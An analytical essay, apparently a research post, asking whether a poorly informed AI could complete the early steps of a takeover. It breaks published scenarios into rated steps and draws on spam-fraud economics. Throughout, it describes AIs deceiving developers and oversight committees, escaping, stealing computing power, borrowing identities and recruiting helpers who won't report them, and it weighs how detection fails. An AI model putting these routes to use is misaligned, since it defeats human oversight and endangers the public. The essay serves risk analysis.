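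Shared errors do help the AIs in one way, by making a premature attack less likely. In titotal's simulation, the first attack comes so early because 1,000 AIs make independent estimates, and some of those are wildly optimistic. If the AIs were copies that all made the same estimate, that estimate would be too optimistic only half the time, and then by about a year and a half on average. Critics therefore can't fully use both arguments against the same group of AIs, because the more alike the AIs are, the more easily one false belief defeats them all, but the less likely it is that one reckless AI gives the others away.

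### Openings that anyone can use

An opportunity that requires no special knowledge is open to everyone, so other people have probably found it already. Economists expect newcomers to keep entering such a trade until the returns barely cover the costs. The shipper in Hayek's example can earn a living because few of his rivals know which ships have room. An AI with only general knowledge lacks that advantage, and many of its rivals may be other AIs that learned from the same public text.

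If online shops pay $5 for a product description that an AI can write for 10 cents, the first AI to do this work keeps $4.90 each time and can earn $40,000 from about 8,200 descriptions. Once thousands of businesses use AI for the same work, the price might fall to 12 cents, and the AI would have to write two million descriptions to earn as much. Websites that receive many automated offers might also make it harder for an AI to earn money by charging for each offer or asking every bidder to prove who they are.

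People who think an AI could succeed with little knowledge can point out that it needs no salary, so it can profit from work that isn't worth a person's time. That helps it against human rivals, but not against companies that run equally cheap AIs. They can also argue that new openings appear all the time and that a fast AI could exploit them first. But to notice them, it would need current knowledge, which it can't get from old text.

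Nintil quotes the writer Gwern's observation that small advantages can have large effects in competition, as when an athlete wins a race by a fraction of a second. An AI that understands customers slightly less well than its rivals do could therefore lose almost every sale to them. One commenter on *The bullseye framework* similarly argues that an agent's chance of gaining control depends mostly on how capable it is compared with other agents, and much less on its absolute capability.

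The argument from competition is weaker for crime, because it assumes that other people would take an opening if they knew about it. Most people wouldn't commit fraud even if they knew exactly how, because they think it is wrong or fear prison. An AI that cared about neither would have fewer rivals in fraud than in honest work, though it would also face banks and police forces that are looking for fraud.

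## The view that missing knowledge can be learned or borrowed on the way

On a third view, the critics are right that an AI needs situated knowledge even to earn money or win trust, but it need not have this knowledge at the start. It could learn from its own attempts or rely on people who already know. New shopkeepers do both when they stock a little of everything to see what sells in their street and ask the shopkeeper next door for advice. Whether this would work for an AI depends on how much it would lose while learning and whether the people it asks will help.

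### When the search for knowledge comes first

An AI might start gathering resources to learn more. In *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt imagines a model trained to look up information useful for its tasks. A curious user asks it to collect everything it can find about physics. It stops after five or ten facts, but the user gets it to continue in a loop and leaves it running for weeks. The model tends to continue the pattern of its own past output, so the drive to gather information eventually overrides its safety training. It works out that more computing power would speed up the search, so it breaks into other machines and runs thousands of copies of itself. It also gets into surveillance cameras and messaging servers. Once it realises that people will discover it and shut it down, it attacks power grids and communication networks to stop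 them.

By the time the model in this story does anything decisive, it has gained a great deal of situated knowledge from the cameras and messages. But Steinhardt assumes that the model already has superhuman hacking skills and can plan as well as a person, so the story doesn't show that a badly informed AI could get through the first break-ins unnoticed. He gives each of his four scenarios a 3–20% chance that something like it is possible, and ranks this one third for plausibility.

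He finds another of the four more plausible. In it, companies use AIs to make money, and the AIs become very persuasive by testing messages on millions of users at once. An AI in that position can learn from its mistakes with little risk to itself, because its employer pays for them and an advertisement that gets no clicks doesn't alarm anyone.

### What nobody can predict

Some things remain unpredictable however much an AI learns. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue this from chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Detailed forecasts more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

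In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through a simpler case, a ball bouncing between three round discs that have a radius of 2 cm and stand 5 cm apart. Any uncertainty about the ball's path grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An uncertainty the width of an atom grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and by then nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc. Better instruments help little. A player who knows the ball's path to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it within four bounces, and measuring a million times more precisely lets the player follow it for fewer than nine more.

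Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much chaos affects what people do. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) rejects stories in which an AI wins through a long chain of events that starts with a remark changing someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, because no intelligence could foresee every link in such a chain.

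The usual reply is that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on such predictions. Heninger describes expert pinball players doing this. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores well and brings it back. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning, yet people carry out plans while living among chaotic systems. It adds that people can control some of these systems. For example, a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) swings unpredictably, but a fast vibration will hold it upright.

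This reply is mostly convincing for the early steps. An AI that sends a thousand offers needs to know roughly how many people will accept, but not which ones. Heninger and Johnson agree that the overall statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, although in more complicated systems the statistics can shift without warning.

Chaos matters more when the AI has to deal with one person for a long time. AI Impacts notes that people who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their efforts every day. Similarly, an AI that can't foresee what a business partner will do next month has to stay in touch and keep adjusting its plans, and each contact is another chance to make a mistake that the partner notices.

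### The price of learning by trial

The critics' answer to the third view, given in the essay *Limits to Learning*, is that an AI could collect the data for something as unprecedented as taking over the world only "by trying and conspicuously failing". The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days, but it could play as many practice games against itself as it needed, which is not possible in the real economy.

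People have long taken the early steps, such as finding clients and renting computers, and many have written about what went wrong. In the discussion of the essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a commenter argued that such records reduce the number of failures a learner needs. The essay's author agreed, but answered that no records exist for something radically new. Because the early steps are familiar, an AI should be able to avoid many beginners' mistakes by reading. It would still have to find out for itself what works in a particular market this month.

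Suppose it is choosing between two kinds of offer. One succeeds 1% of the time and the other 2%, but the AI doesn't know which is which. After *n* attempts with each, it can expect the better offer to be ahead by 0.01*n* successes. Luck will make the actual gap larger or smaller, with a standard deviation of

√(*n* × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98)) = √(0.0295*n*).

A common standard in statistics is a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To meet it, the expected gap has to be about 2.8 standard deviations, so

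*n* = 2.8² × 0.0295 / 0.01² ≈ 2,300.

The AI would have to try each offer about 2,300 times, and could expect about 23 successes from one and 46 from the other. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference, it would need about 3,100 attempts with each.

The 4,600 attempts cost only $460 at 10 cents each, but the risk of ruin is a bigger problem. If one attempt in ten thousand ends in ruin, the AI has a 37% chance of being ruined before it finishes the test. Comparing ten offers instead of two takes 23,000 attempts, which the AI has only a 10% chance of completing. If replies are slow, the market may also have changed by the time the results are in.

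These figures somewhat overstate how many attempts the AI needs, because it can make money without being certain which offer is better. After 500 attempts with each offer, the better one will be ahead almost nine times in ten, and the AI can start to favour it. Large differences show up sooner. About 100 attempts with each are enough to tell a 1% success rate from a 10% one, so the worst misjudgements take the fewest attempts to discover. Copies of the AI can divide the attempts and pool the results, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of clumsy offers that outsiders receive.

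### When there is only one try

All of this assumes thousands of similar targets, an assumption that research on the economics of cybercrime shows is important. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that cost about the same however many users they reach from attacks that take effort for each user. Attackers who use the second kind reach far fewer people, so they need unusually valuable targets. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* concludes that many technically possible attacks make no economic sense.

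Honest business has the same divide, as the earlier examples of translation jobs and a banking licence suggest. An AI that can choose from millions of small clients can treat the first few thousand as practice, but it can't measure a success rate when dealing with one particular bank or the only regulator. It would learn from a refusal that something in the application was wrong, but perhaps not which of twenty answers. It could practise on other banks first, but only if they work in much the same way and don't tell each other about its attempts.

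*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent that explores enough to end up acting optimally in any computable environment. The paper proves that if the agent can be destroyed, and nothing it does can bring near-perfect rewards forever, it is certain to end up either destroyed or incapacitated. An agent that keeps trying everything will eventually try something that destroys it. But an AI that only wants to earn a living doesn't have to try everything, so the proof shows the danger of thorough exploration without ruling out cautious learning.

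Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask how an agent could learn when a single mistake may be irreparable. Trial and error alone won't work, because the agent can't tell which untried actions would be disastrous. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do, but in general it must still either ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. It can do better if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and advice that was safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. Over time, the agent can then avoid disaster almost as well as the mentor does, while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards. These agents follow an ordinary strategy most of the time and ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

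This is the best theoretical support for the third view, because it shows that borrowed knowledge can replace experiments that an agent could not survive. But Plaut and colleagues have in mind a mentor who supervises the agent, such as a doctor overseeing an AI doctor. A misaligned AI acting alone would have to find a mentor who would neither mislead nor report it.

### The limits of borrowed knowledge

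*Limits to Learning* gives the example of Arctic explorers who starved because they lacked what the local Inuit knew about hunting, clothing and shelter. Other outsiders, such as conquerors, got local knowledge from interpreters and native allies. An AI could likewise get it by hiring workers, paying brokers or taking on partners. The clerk in the earlier example could tell it who approves invoices at his firm. When helpers have knowledge they can't explain, they can still use it for the AI by doing the job themselves.

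Finding someone to hire is not difficult. RentAHuman, a marketplace aimed at AI agents, advertises more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries on its front page, *Hire humans for any task*. It suggests sending people to inspect a shop or collect a package. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined 303 paid tasks on the site and found that 32.7% were posted through software channels. People can also use software to post tasks, so this doesn't mean AIs were acting on their own.

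It is harder to know whether the helper has understood the task and done it. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited 981 listings, nearly all from RentAHuman, for the proof of work they demanded. The coding scheme used 11 categories for the kinds of evidence alone. The audit covered only what listings asked for, so it can't show how often workers cheat or misunderstand. Proof also has limits when the AI is buying knowledge. A photograph can confirm that a shop is open, but not that the worker is right about whether its owner would deal with a stranger.

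Cheating can destroy a market. The economist George Akerlof showed this with used cars, and the same reasoning applies to advice. Suppose brokers' minimum prices are spread evenly from $0 to $100, depending on how good their help is, and a client values each broker's help at 1.5 times that broker's minimum. If the client can't judge quality and offers $60, only brokers with minimums below $60 will accept. Their average minimum is $30, so their help is worth an average of $45 to the client, who has overpaid. The client would overpay at any other price too, so nobody trades, even though the client values every broker's help at more than the broker would accept for it.

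Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, apply this reasoning to online markets for stolen data. They describe cheats as a tax on every transaction, and believe that newcomers who deal with anonymous partners there are almost certain to be cheated. People with established partners avoid the tax by trading with them repeatedly. Greene (2024), in *Trusting the Untrustworthy*, points out that criminals still manage to cooperate, because the possible profits are high enough that they find ways around the lack of trust. An AI could eventually do the same, but as a newcomer it would lose money to cheats when it could least afford to. Lawful markets are safer because they offer reviews, courts and services that hold a payment until the work is done, though an AI that had to hide what it was could hardly take anyone to court.

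Helpers may also report the AI. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, there is about a 36% chance that none of fifty helpers will. A partner who knows enough about the AI's plans to correct them has much more to report than someone who photographs a shopfront, so the AI takes a greater risk with its most useful advisers.

The AI also has to choose its helpers, and telling a good broker from a bad one takes some of the knowledge it is trying to buy. It can partly get around this by asking several people the same question, or by including questions it can already answer. Both methods cost money, and neither helps if all the helpers share the same mistaken belief.

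### Evidence that would separate the three views

Researchers could test the three views by giving copies of one AI the same budget and lawful business to run in an unfamiliar market. One group would get a full briefing on local conditions. A second would get no briefing. A third would get no briefing and would lose its records after every attempt, so it couldn't learn. A fourth would also get no briefing but could pay local advisers.

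If the early steps require little knowledge, even the AIs that can't learn should make money. If detailed knowledge is necessary from the start, all the AIs without a briefing should run out of money or lose their accounts before they can improve, whether or not they keep records or pay for advice. If missing knowledge can be learned or borrowed on the way, the AIs with records or advisers should begin badly and then catch up with the briefed group, while those that can't learn keep failing. The researchers would have to decide beforehand how many failures to allow, because a supporter of this third view could otherwise say that the AI needed more time. They should also count how many failures led someone to investigate, since an AI that learns only after a hundred complaints has given people plenty of warning.

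Human newcomers can provide similar evidence if researchers follow the same people from the start. In many trades, newcomers who are still there after a year do better on average than beginners. This could be because people learn, or only because those who knew too little have already left.

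## Which steps of published takeover scenarios need detailed knowledge

Takeover scenarios are invented, and their writers decide whether the AI succeeds. They are therefore poor evidence of whether a badly informed AI would succeed, but they show what people who take the danger seriously think an AI would have to do. Six of them, ranging from a few sentences to three chapters of a book, are specific enough to break into steps.

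### How much the AI starts with

The scenarios differ most in how much help the AI gets at the beginning. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) gives its AI a great deal of help. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks and rewards it when people judge its work to be good. Alex learns to look safe and helpful because that earns the most reward. Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to work on research, and the profits can pay for hardware to run more of them. The copies seize control once they expect to succeed. By then, people no longer understand much of what the copies are doing.

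*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story in more detail. OpenBrain, an imaginary company, develops models called Agent-1 to Agent-5. It catches Agent-4 sabotaging safety research, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the committee's confidence, becomes an adviser to senior officials and directs the building of robot factories. In 2030, an AI that the American and Chinese systems have designed together kills humanity.

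Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, also starts inside a company but soon escapes. According to SuperSummary's study guide to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the company runs Sable on 200,000 AI chips for 16 hours to solve mathematical problems. Sable arranges its thoughts so that its next round of training will make later copies follow its plan. Once business customers are running those copies, the copies steal the model and gain the use of 2,000 chips elsewhere. Over the next two months, copies of a smaller version work as remote freelancers, run scams and befriend lonely people. Sable then sabotages rival developers and causes a pandemic. Three years after its escape, it makes itself superintelligent.

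In *AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs*, a story posted on an online forum, the developer trains a model to maximise profit and sets up a company, AI Test LLC, for it to run. The model does only moderately well in business, partly because some people want to meet a business partner in person before trusting them. It finds that theft makes more money, steals from banks, and takes over outside data centres to run copies of itself. The copies exploit rivalries between governments, and the most advanced copy builds robots and starts killing everyone so that nobody can stop it from adding money to the company's account.

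In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), an alternative to the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, people release "rogue AIs", which copy themselves from server to server with no human in control. The AIs spread from mid-2026, after a developer publishes a sufficiently capable model. Many start with money from the people who released them and instructions to earn more. This is a takeover scenario only in a loose sense, because it ends with two blocs of countries sharing power under superintelligent oversight, but it describes the early steps at length.

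Yudkowsky's sketch in *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the AI the least help. The AI gets access to the internet, buys services from commercial laboratories, and bribes or persuades someone who does not know it is an AI. It ends up with self-replicating machines that kill everyone. Yudkowsky does not explain where the AI gets the money.

Two of the six scenarios, Cotra's and *AI 2027*, skip most of the early steps because the developer supplies the computing power and much of the trust. Developers also supply these in Holden Karnofsky's argument that AIs could prevail by sheer numbers. In three more scenarios, the AI starts with some resources: Sable has its developer's chips and customers, the forum story's model has a ready-made company, and many of the rogue AIs have somebody else's money. Critics who doubt that an AI could earn its first dollar alone may be right, but their objection doesn't apply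 to stories in which the AI never has to. Those stories also give little support to the claim that an AI can complete the early steps while knowing little, because their AIs know their developers well.

### Rating the steps

The table below rates 22 steps by the kind of knowledge they need, how soon the AI would learn whether an attempt had worked, how many attempts it could make, and who would see a failure. The ratings are the writer's own, and someone who divided the scenarios into different steps would get somewhat different totals. Late steps are those in which the AI puts its resources to decisive use.

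Some late steps need knowledge that nobody has yet, listed in the table as "new science". No text contains this knowledge, so it differs from general knowledge, and it also differs from situated knowledge because a discovery made in one laboratory works in any other.

A step is rated as needing less detailed knowledge when it has many suitable targets. In an older version of Yudkowsky's story, which appears in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, the AI has to find at least one person on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool. Millions of people would be suitable, so general knowledge of how people behave might be enough, whereas winning over one particular official would take knowledge of that official.

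| Scenario | Step | Stage | Knowledge needed | Feedback | Attempts possible | Who would see a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Win evaluators' approval | Early | Situated | Minutes to days | Many | The developer |
| | Earn profits that pay for more chips | Early | Both | Weeks | Many | The developer and its customers |
| | Seize control | Late | Situated | Hours | Few | The developer |
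| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Win over the oversight committee | Early | Situated | Days | Few | The company and the government |
| | Become an adviser to officials | Early | Situated | Days | Few | The officials |
| | Build a robot economy | Late | Both | Weeks or months | Many | Workers, investors and governments |
| | Kill humanity | Late | New science | Hours | None | Everyone |
| Sable story | Influence its next round of training | Early | Situated | One day | Few | The developer |
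| | Get computing power elsewhere | Early | Both | Hours or days | Many | The owners of the machines |
| | Earn money as freelancers | Early | General | Days | Many | Clients |
| | Sabotage rival developers | Late | Situated | Weeks or months | Few | Rivals and intelligence agencies |
| | Cause a pandemic | Late | New science | Weeks | None | Everyone |
| | Make itself superintelligent | Late | New science | Unclear | Many | Hardly anyone |
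| *AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs* | Run a company for profit | Early | Both | Days | Many | Customers and the developer |
| | Steal money and computing power | Early | Both | Hours | Few | Banks, data centres and the developer |
| | Set governments against each other | Late | Situated | Days | Few | The governments |
| | Replace workers with robots | Late | Both | Weeks | Many | Everyone |
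| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Earn money to pay for more copies | Early | General | Days | Many | Clients, victims and banks |
| | Rent computing power | Early | Both | Hours | Many | Cloud companies |
| | Attack infrastructure | Late | Situated | Hours | Many | Operators and governments |
| *AGI Ruin* | Get a stranger to help | Early | General | Hours or days | Many | The stranger |
| | Build and use self-replicating machines | Late | New science | Unclear | Few | Perhaps nobody in time |

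### Whether knowledge needs rise over time

Defenders say that an AI needs detailed knowledge only in the late steps, and the ratings partly support this. General knowledge is enough for three of the twelve early steps but for none of the ten late ones. The clearest increase is in the need for new science, which is required for four late steps and no early ones. But the need for situated knowledge hardly rises, since four early steps and four late ones depend mainly on it.

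An AI can get situated knowledge by asking or by looking things up, but new science usually takes experiments. Sokolsky's objection that new technology needs long trial and error therefore applies mainly to those four late steps. Other people's research can also fill a scientific gap. The older version of Yudkowsky's story begins with the AI solving the protein folding problem, which is how to work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could do this, but he writes in *AGI Ruin* that the objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts such shapes. AlphaFold 2 would not give an AI situated knowledge, such as who would be willing to work for it.

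The four early steps that rely most on situated knowledge all happen inside the developer or through its contacts. Alex has to know what its evaluators like, Sable has to know how its developer will train it next, and Agent-5 has to know what will reassure a committee and several officials. In these stories, the AIs get this knowledge easily because the developer supplies most of it. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks, and Alex learns its evaluators' preferences from their ratings. Agent-5 can read the company's emails and internal messages.

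An AI working from outside needs less situated knowledge for its early steps but has to find it unaided. Yudkowsky gives a reason to think a very capable AI could manage with little evidence. One bit of information, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the probability an agent has spread over possible explanations. By that measure, the answers to ten well-chosen questions could identify the one person who approves invoices in a firm of 1,000. But the questions would have to be about that firm, and an outsider would first have to get somebody to answer them.

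A legal identity is the clearest example of something an AI needs early and can't get by reading. Banks need to identify their customers, and even a perfect understanding of the rules wouldn't give an AI an identity to show them. In most of the scenarios, people solve this problem. The forum story's developer registers a company, many of the rogue AIs pay their earnings into accounts that belong to the people who released them, and Sable works through human intermediaries. One commenter on *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* imagined an AI that runs a hundred blogs and takes freelance jobs under many names, but said only that any banking challenge "would quickly get sorted out". An AI without an identity would have to borrow one, so it would need to gain somebody's trust before it could keep any money.

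Some late steps are exceptions too, because they are mostly a matter of scale. By the end of 2028 in *AI 2027*, factories are producing a million new robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that this robot economy would double in about a year if it were self-sufficient, and faster while it can trade with people. The first factory might require a lot of local knowledge, but much of what the AI learned there would help it build the hundredth. In the scenario, Agent-5 still isn't omniscient in 2028. It has only a few months' experience of most professions, and for a short time some people are still better than it at certain niche skills. By then its ignorance does it little harm, because it has the resources to work around what it doesn't know and people almost always accept its recommendations.

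From the early steps to the late ones, the number of possible attempts falls more clearly than the need for situated knowledge rises. Eight of the twelve early steps allow many attempts, compared with four of the ten late ones. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a friendly AI that has to do something drastic to stop others from building a dangerous one. His example is destroying all the world's AI chips, and he says nobody gets a thousand failed tries at that, because people will notice.

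But some early steps allow few attempts. An AI that misjudges a stranger can approach another, but one that misjudges OpenBrain's only oversight committee has no other to try. Three of the four early steps that allow few attempts also depend mainly on situated knowledge, so an AI inside a company could ruin its chances with a single misjudgement long before it tried anything decisive. Some late steps, by contrast, allow repeated failure. Sable's first attempt to improve itself fails, and it tries again years later. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, most of the attacks on infrastructure also fail, but the AIs responsible keep choosing targets that are poorly defended because other attackers ignore them.

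### Failures that people notice but do not stop

The AIs in these stories make mistakes, and people often notice. In *AI 2027*, researchers at OpenBrain find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower takes their memo to the *New York Times*. The scenario has two endings. In the one where the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, researchers stop the copies of Agent-4 from communicating freely, question them separately and catch them telling contradictory lies, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. The endings diverge because two committee members vote differently, although Agent-4 is equally well informed at the time of the vote in both.

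In two of the other stories, people keep quiet for money. A cloud company in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* notices unusual accounts and suspects a highly capable AI is behind them. Reporting it would probably mean losing the AI without compensation, so the company or one of its employees sells access to the model. In the forum story, a bank sees an account growing faster than any before it but stays silent because it is profiting. The developer notices something wrong about 20 hours after the first large attack. Officials then take eight hours to agree to cut off the outside data centre, and experts take another ten to discover copies in other countries.

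Sable's attacks are discovered too, but intelligence agencies blame human hackers. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds this hard to believe. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture still unproven when the book came out, and Kraus thinks people in a world with such capable AI would surely suspect one. For the same reason, he doubts that the plague could last for years without anyone suspecting an AI.

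Cotra describes how a mistake might even help the AI. If Magma caught Alex making a premature grab for power, the simplest response would be to train Alex not to behave that way. She expects this to teach Alex patience, because it would learn to avoid only the actions that people could detect and punish. This outcome depends on her deliberate assumption that Magma takes only the most basic precautions.

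These stories rely at least as much on weak responses as on well-informed AIs. Some of these responses are more plausible than others. It is easy to believe that a developer would react slowly, since OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before anyone took effective action over the Hugging Face break-in. One reader of the forum story objected that people who deploy a new system watch it "like a hawk". The story's author replied that, according to some engineers, nobody may check for a day, and what happened at OpenAI suggests that even this was optimistic. It is harder to believe that companies would generally stay silent for the sake of profit, since Hugging Face went to the police and banks have to report suspicious payments.

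### Why the authors chose these steps

Kokotajlo and colleagues leave out an escape because they think an AI would have little reason to attempt one. Agent-4 can expect more responsibility if it stays and appears loyal, and if it left, someone would eventually notice. They say they could be wrong if, for example, an AI found it too hard to pass its goals on to its successor, or if copies outside could act faster without human approval. An earlier model in the story, Agent-2, might be able to survive on its own, but they call its prospects over the following weeks uncertain. On their view, an AI would resort to the early steps when it couldn't get the same things by staying.

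Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, wanted an especially slow and comprehensible story, as they explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, and they kept trying to convey "just how many options an escaped AI would have". They could plausibly have had Sable become superintelligent at once and skipped the expansion. In the book, they present the details as illustrations and only the ending as a prediction. Yudkowsky similarly calls his 2022 sketch a "lower-bound model", meaning the least that a sufficiently powerful AI could do.

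Showing that one of Sable's steps would fail doesn't refute the scenario's argument, because the scenario lists other options. But it gives no success rates for them, and several share a requirement, such as an intermediary who keeps quiet. A sceptical commenter on *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* parodied such stories with an AI that takes over the world of 1920 by doing arithmetic over the telephone more cheaply than any human. The commenter's point was that calculators and spreadsheets later did that work without taking over the world.

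In the book, Sable also has an advantage in learning because it thinks with all its chips at once, rather like 200,000 brains that share their memories. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a video version replaced this single mind with many separate copies, partly to make Sable more like today's systems. The video's makers think the story doesn't need major breakthroughs. But separate copies would have to pass on what they learned, and until they did, a hundred of them might make the same mistake with a hundred clients.

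Cotra is the most open about simplifying her scenario. She writes that it is very unlikely to happen in exactly that form, and that she assumed reckless companies to see what would follow without special precautions. She actually expects AIs to improve more slowly and to learn mostly from years of real work. Such AIs would know much more about particular firms and people than an AI that had just left the laboratory. They would also have made many of their beginners' mistakes while working for someone, when failure had few consequences for them.

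### The forecast for November 2026

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* is the easiest of the six to compare with events, because it gives figures for a month that has now passed. It forecast about 100,000 rogue AIs in November 2026. Of these, 70% would be trying to earn money, 20% would be conducting cyberwarfare, 7% would have miscellaneous goals and 3% would be trying to cause destruction. The 70% figure doesn't measure how many succeed in earning money. In the scenario, the rogue AIs are so numerous partly because people give many of them money to start with, and partly because they spend much of what they earn on more copies.

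None of the 100,000 AIs is competent enough yet to attempt major economic disruption, such as triggering a sudden market crash. So in this forecast, AIs start earning money well before they can do anything that depends on a detailed understanding of markets. Defenders of takeover scenarios would expect this order, but a forecaster who shares their view would naturally predict it.

By December 2026, real incidents had shown some of the abilities in the forecast. The forecast described rogue AIs as having roughly the hacking skills of human professionals, which fits the Hugging Face break-in, and ROME had diverted computing power even earlier. But in neither incident did an AI pay for its own computing power with money it had earned. The incidents therefore make the forecast's description of AI abilities more credible, but they don't support its figure of 100,000 or the idea that most rogue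 AIs would be earning money.

A lack of confirmed cases would not by itself prove the number wrong, because a client may never learn that a freelancer was an AI. But so many AIs would find it hard to stay hidden for long. If each of the 70,000 AIs earning money dealt with one person a day, and one in ten thousand of those people recognised the AI and reported it, there would be seven reports a day, or more than 200 a month, from unconnected people. In the scenario, governments also hastily assemble teams to hunt the AIs, and the public briefly panics. Nobody could overlook these events, so they are better tests of the forecast than any attempt to count AIs that are hiding.

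## Do failed attempts cost little? The evidence from mass fraud

Most of the rogue AIs in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* are trying to earn money, and an AI that knew little about the people it dealt with would fail at this far more often than it succeeded. Criminals who send the same email to millions of strangers know nothing about them, and nearly every email fails, but this kind of fraud has continued for decades. Researchers have measured how often these attempts succeed and estimated what they cost, so mass fraud is a good test of whether making many attempts can compensate for knowing little about the targets.

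### One sale in twelve million emails

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale by getting inside the Storm botnet, a network of computers that criminals had infected and controlled remotely. Most of Storm's machines sent emails, while others passed on instructions from the criminals' own servers. The researchers ran eight of the machines that relayed instructions and changed the links in some of the emails, which Storm would have sent anyway, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. The copy of Storm's online pharmacy let visitors fill a basket but showed an error page when they tried to pay, so the researchers counted attempted purchases rather than completed sales.

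Over 26 days, Storm's servers directed these machines to send 347.6 million pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them. The site had 10,522 visitors, and 28 of them tried to buy something, about one for every 12.4 million emails. Their attempted orders totaled $2,731.88.

Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had redirected about 1.5% of Storm's activity. Scaling up, they put the whole network's revenue from pharmacy spam at roughly $7,000 a day, and about $3.5 million a year if the spam never stopped. The operators' profit would have been smaller, because the drug supplier probably took about half of the revenue and sending the emails cost money. Criminals who sent spam for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails, while the pharmacy emails brought in less than $8 per million. After the supplier's share, someone paying the going rate would have spent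 about $20 for every $1 earned. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's owners were selling the drugs themselves, in which case their main expense would have been the work of two or three good programmers.

So failures cost almost nothing, but only for people who already owned a botnet. A newcomer who had to pay for delivery would have lost money sending the same emails with the same success rate. Storm's success rate was also far lower than in the earlier example, where one attempt in a thousand brought in $500.

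The other consequences of failure fell on the infected machines. Mail providers use shared lists of addresses that send spam, and 81% of the Storm machines that reported back appeared on one such list. Of those listed only after they began sending, half were listed within an hour and a half. Most providers then let through fewer of a listed machine's emails. This was a continuing but manageable loss for Storm's owners, because other emails spread the infection and could recruit an estimated 3,500 to 8,500 new machines a day.

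Many of the emails also failed for the same reason, which was that a provider's filter recognised the campaign. After that, sending more emails to that provider achieved very little. In the researchers' test accounts, none of Storm's emails reached a Hotmail inbox, and only about seven in every 100,000 pharmacy emails reached a Gmail inbox. Storm got around the filters by emailing people at thousands of providers, many of which seemed to have no effective filter.

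Local knowledge doesn't seem to have mattered much. People in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria responded at the highest rates and people in the United States at the lowest, but most countries ranked similarly whether the emails advertised drugs or a fake greeting card. Kanich and colleagues infer that spam filters and public awareness explain most of the differences between countries, and that local tastes explain very few of them. This supports the defenders of takeover scenarios, who think an AI could succeed at such a task without knowing its targets.

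The success rate is uncertain. With only 28 sales, the true average for such a campaign could easily have been anywhere from 19 to 40, and Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other campaigns. They also studied a botnet that was already large, and nobody has similar figures for criminals who gave up before building one that size.

### Why fraudsters need to choose their victims

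An email costs almost nothing to send, but many frauds also require a conversation with each person who replies. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines emails that promise a share of a fortune to anyone who helps to move it abroad, and then ask for fees in advance. Nigeria is so well known for this fraud that naming it makes the story less believable. Herley argues that this saves the fraudster work, because most people delete the email and the few who reply are unusually likely to pay. A more believable story would attract more replies, including some from people who would pay, but also many from people who would take up the fraudster's time and then back out.

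Suppose that a share *d* of the population would pay if the fraudster pursued them. Each of these people yields a profit *G*, and pursuing anyone else wastes effort worth *C*. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

If one person in a hundred would pay, a success has to earn more than 99 times what a failure costs. Otherwise the fraudster has to be selective. If he pursues a share *t* of the people who would pay and a share *f* of those who wouldn't, his expected profit from a population of *N* people is

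*N* × (*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*).

The fraudster can reduce *f* only by being stricter about whom he pursues, which also reduces *t*. When victims become rarer, he therefore has fewer to find and can profitably pursue a smaller share of them.

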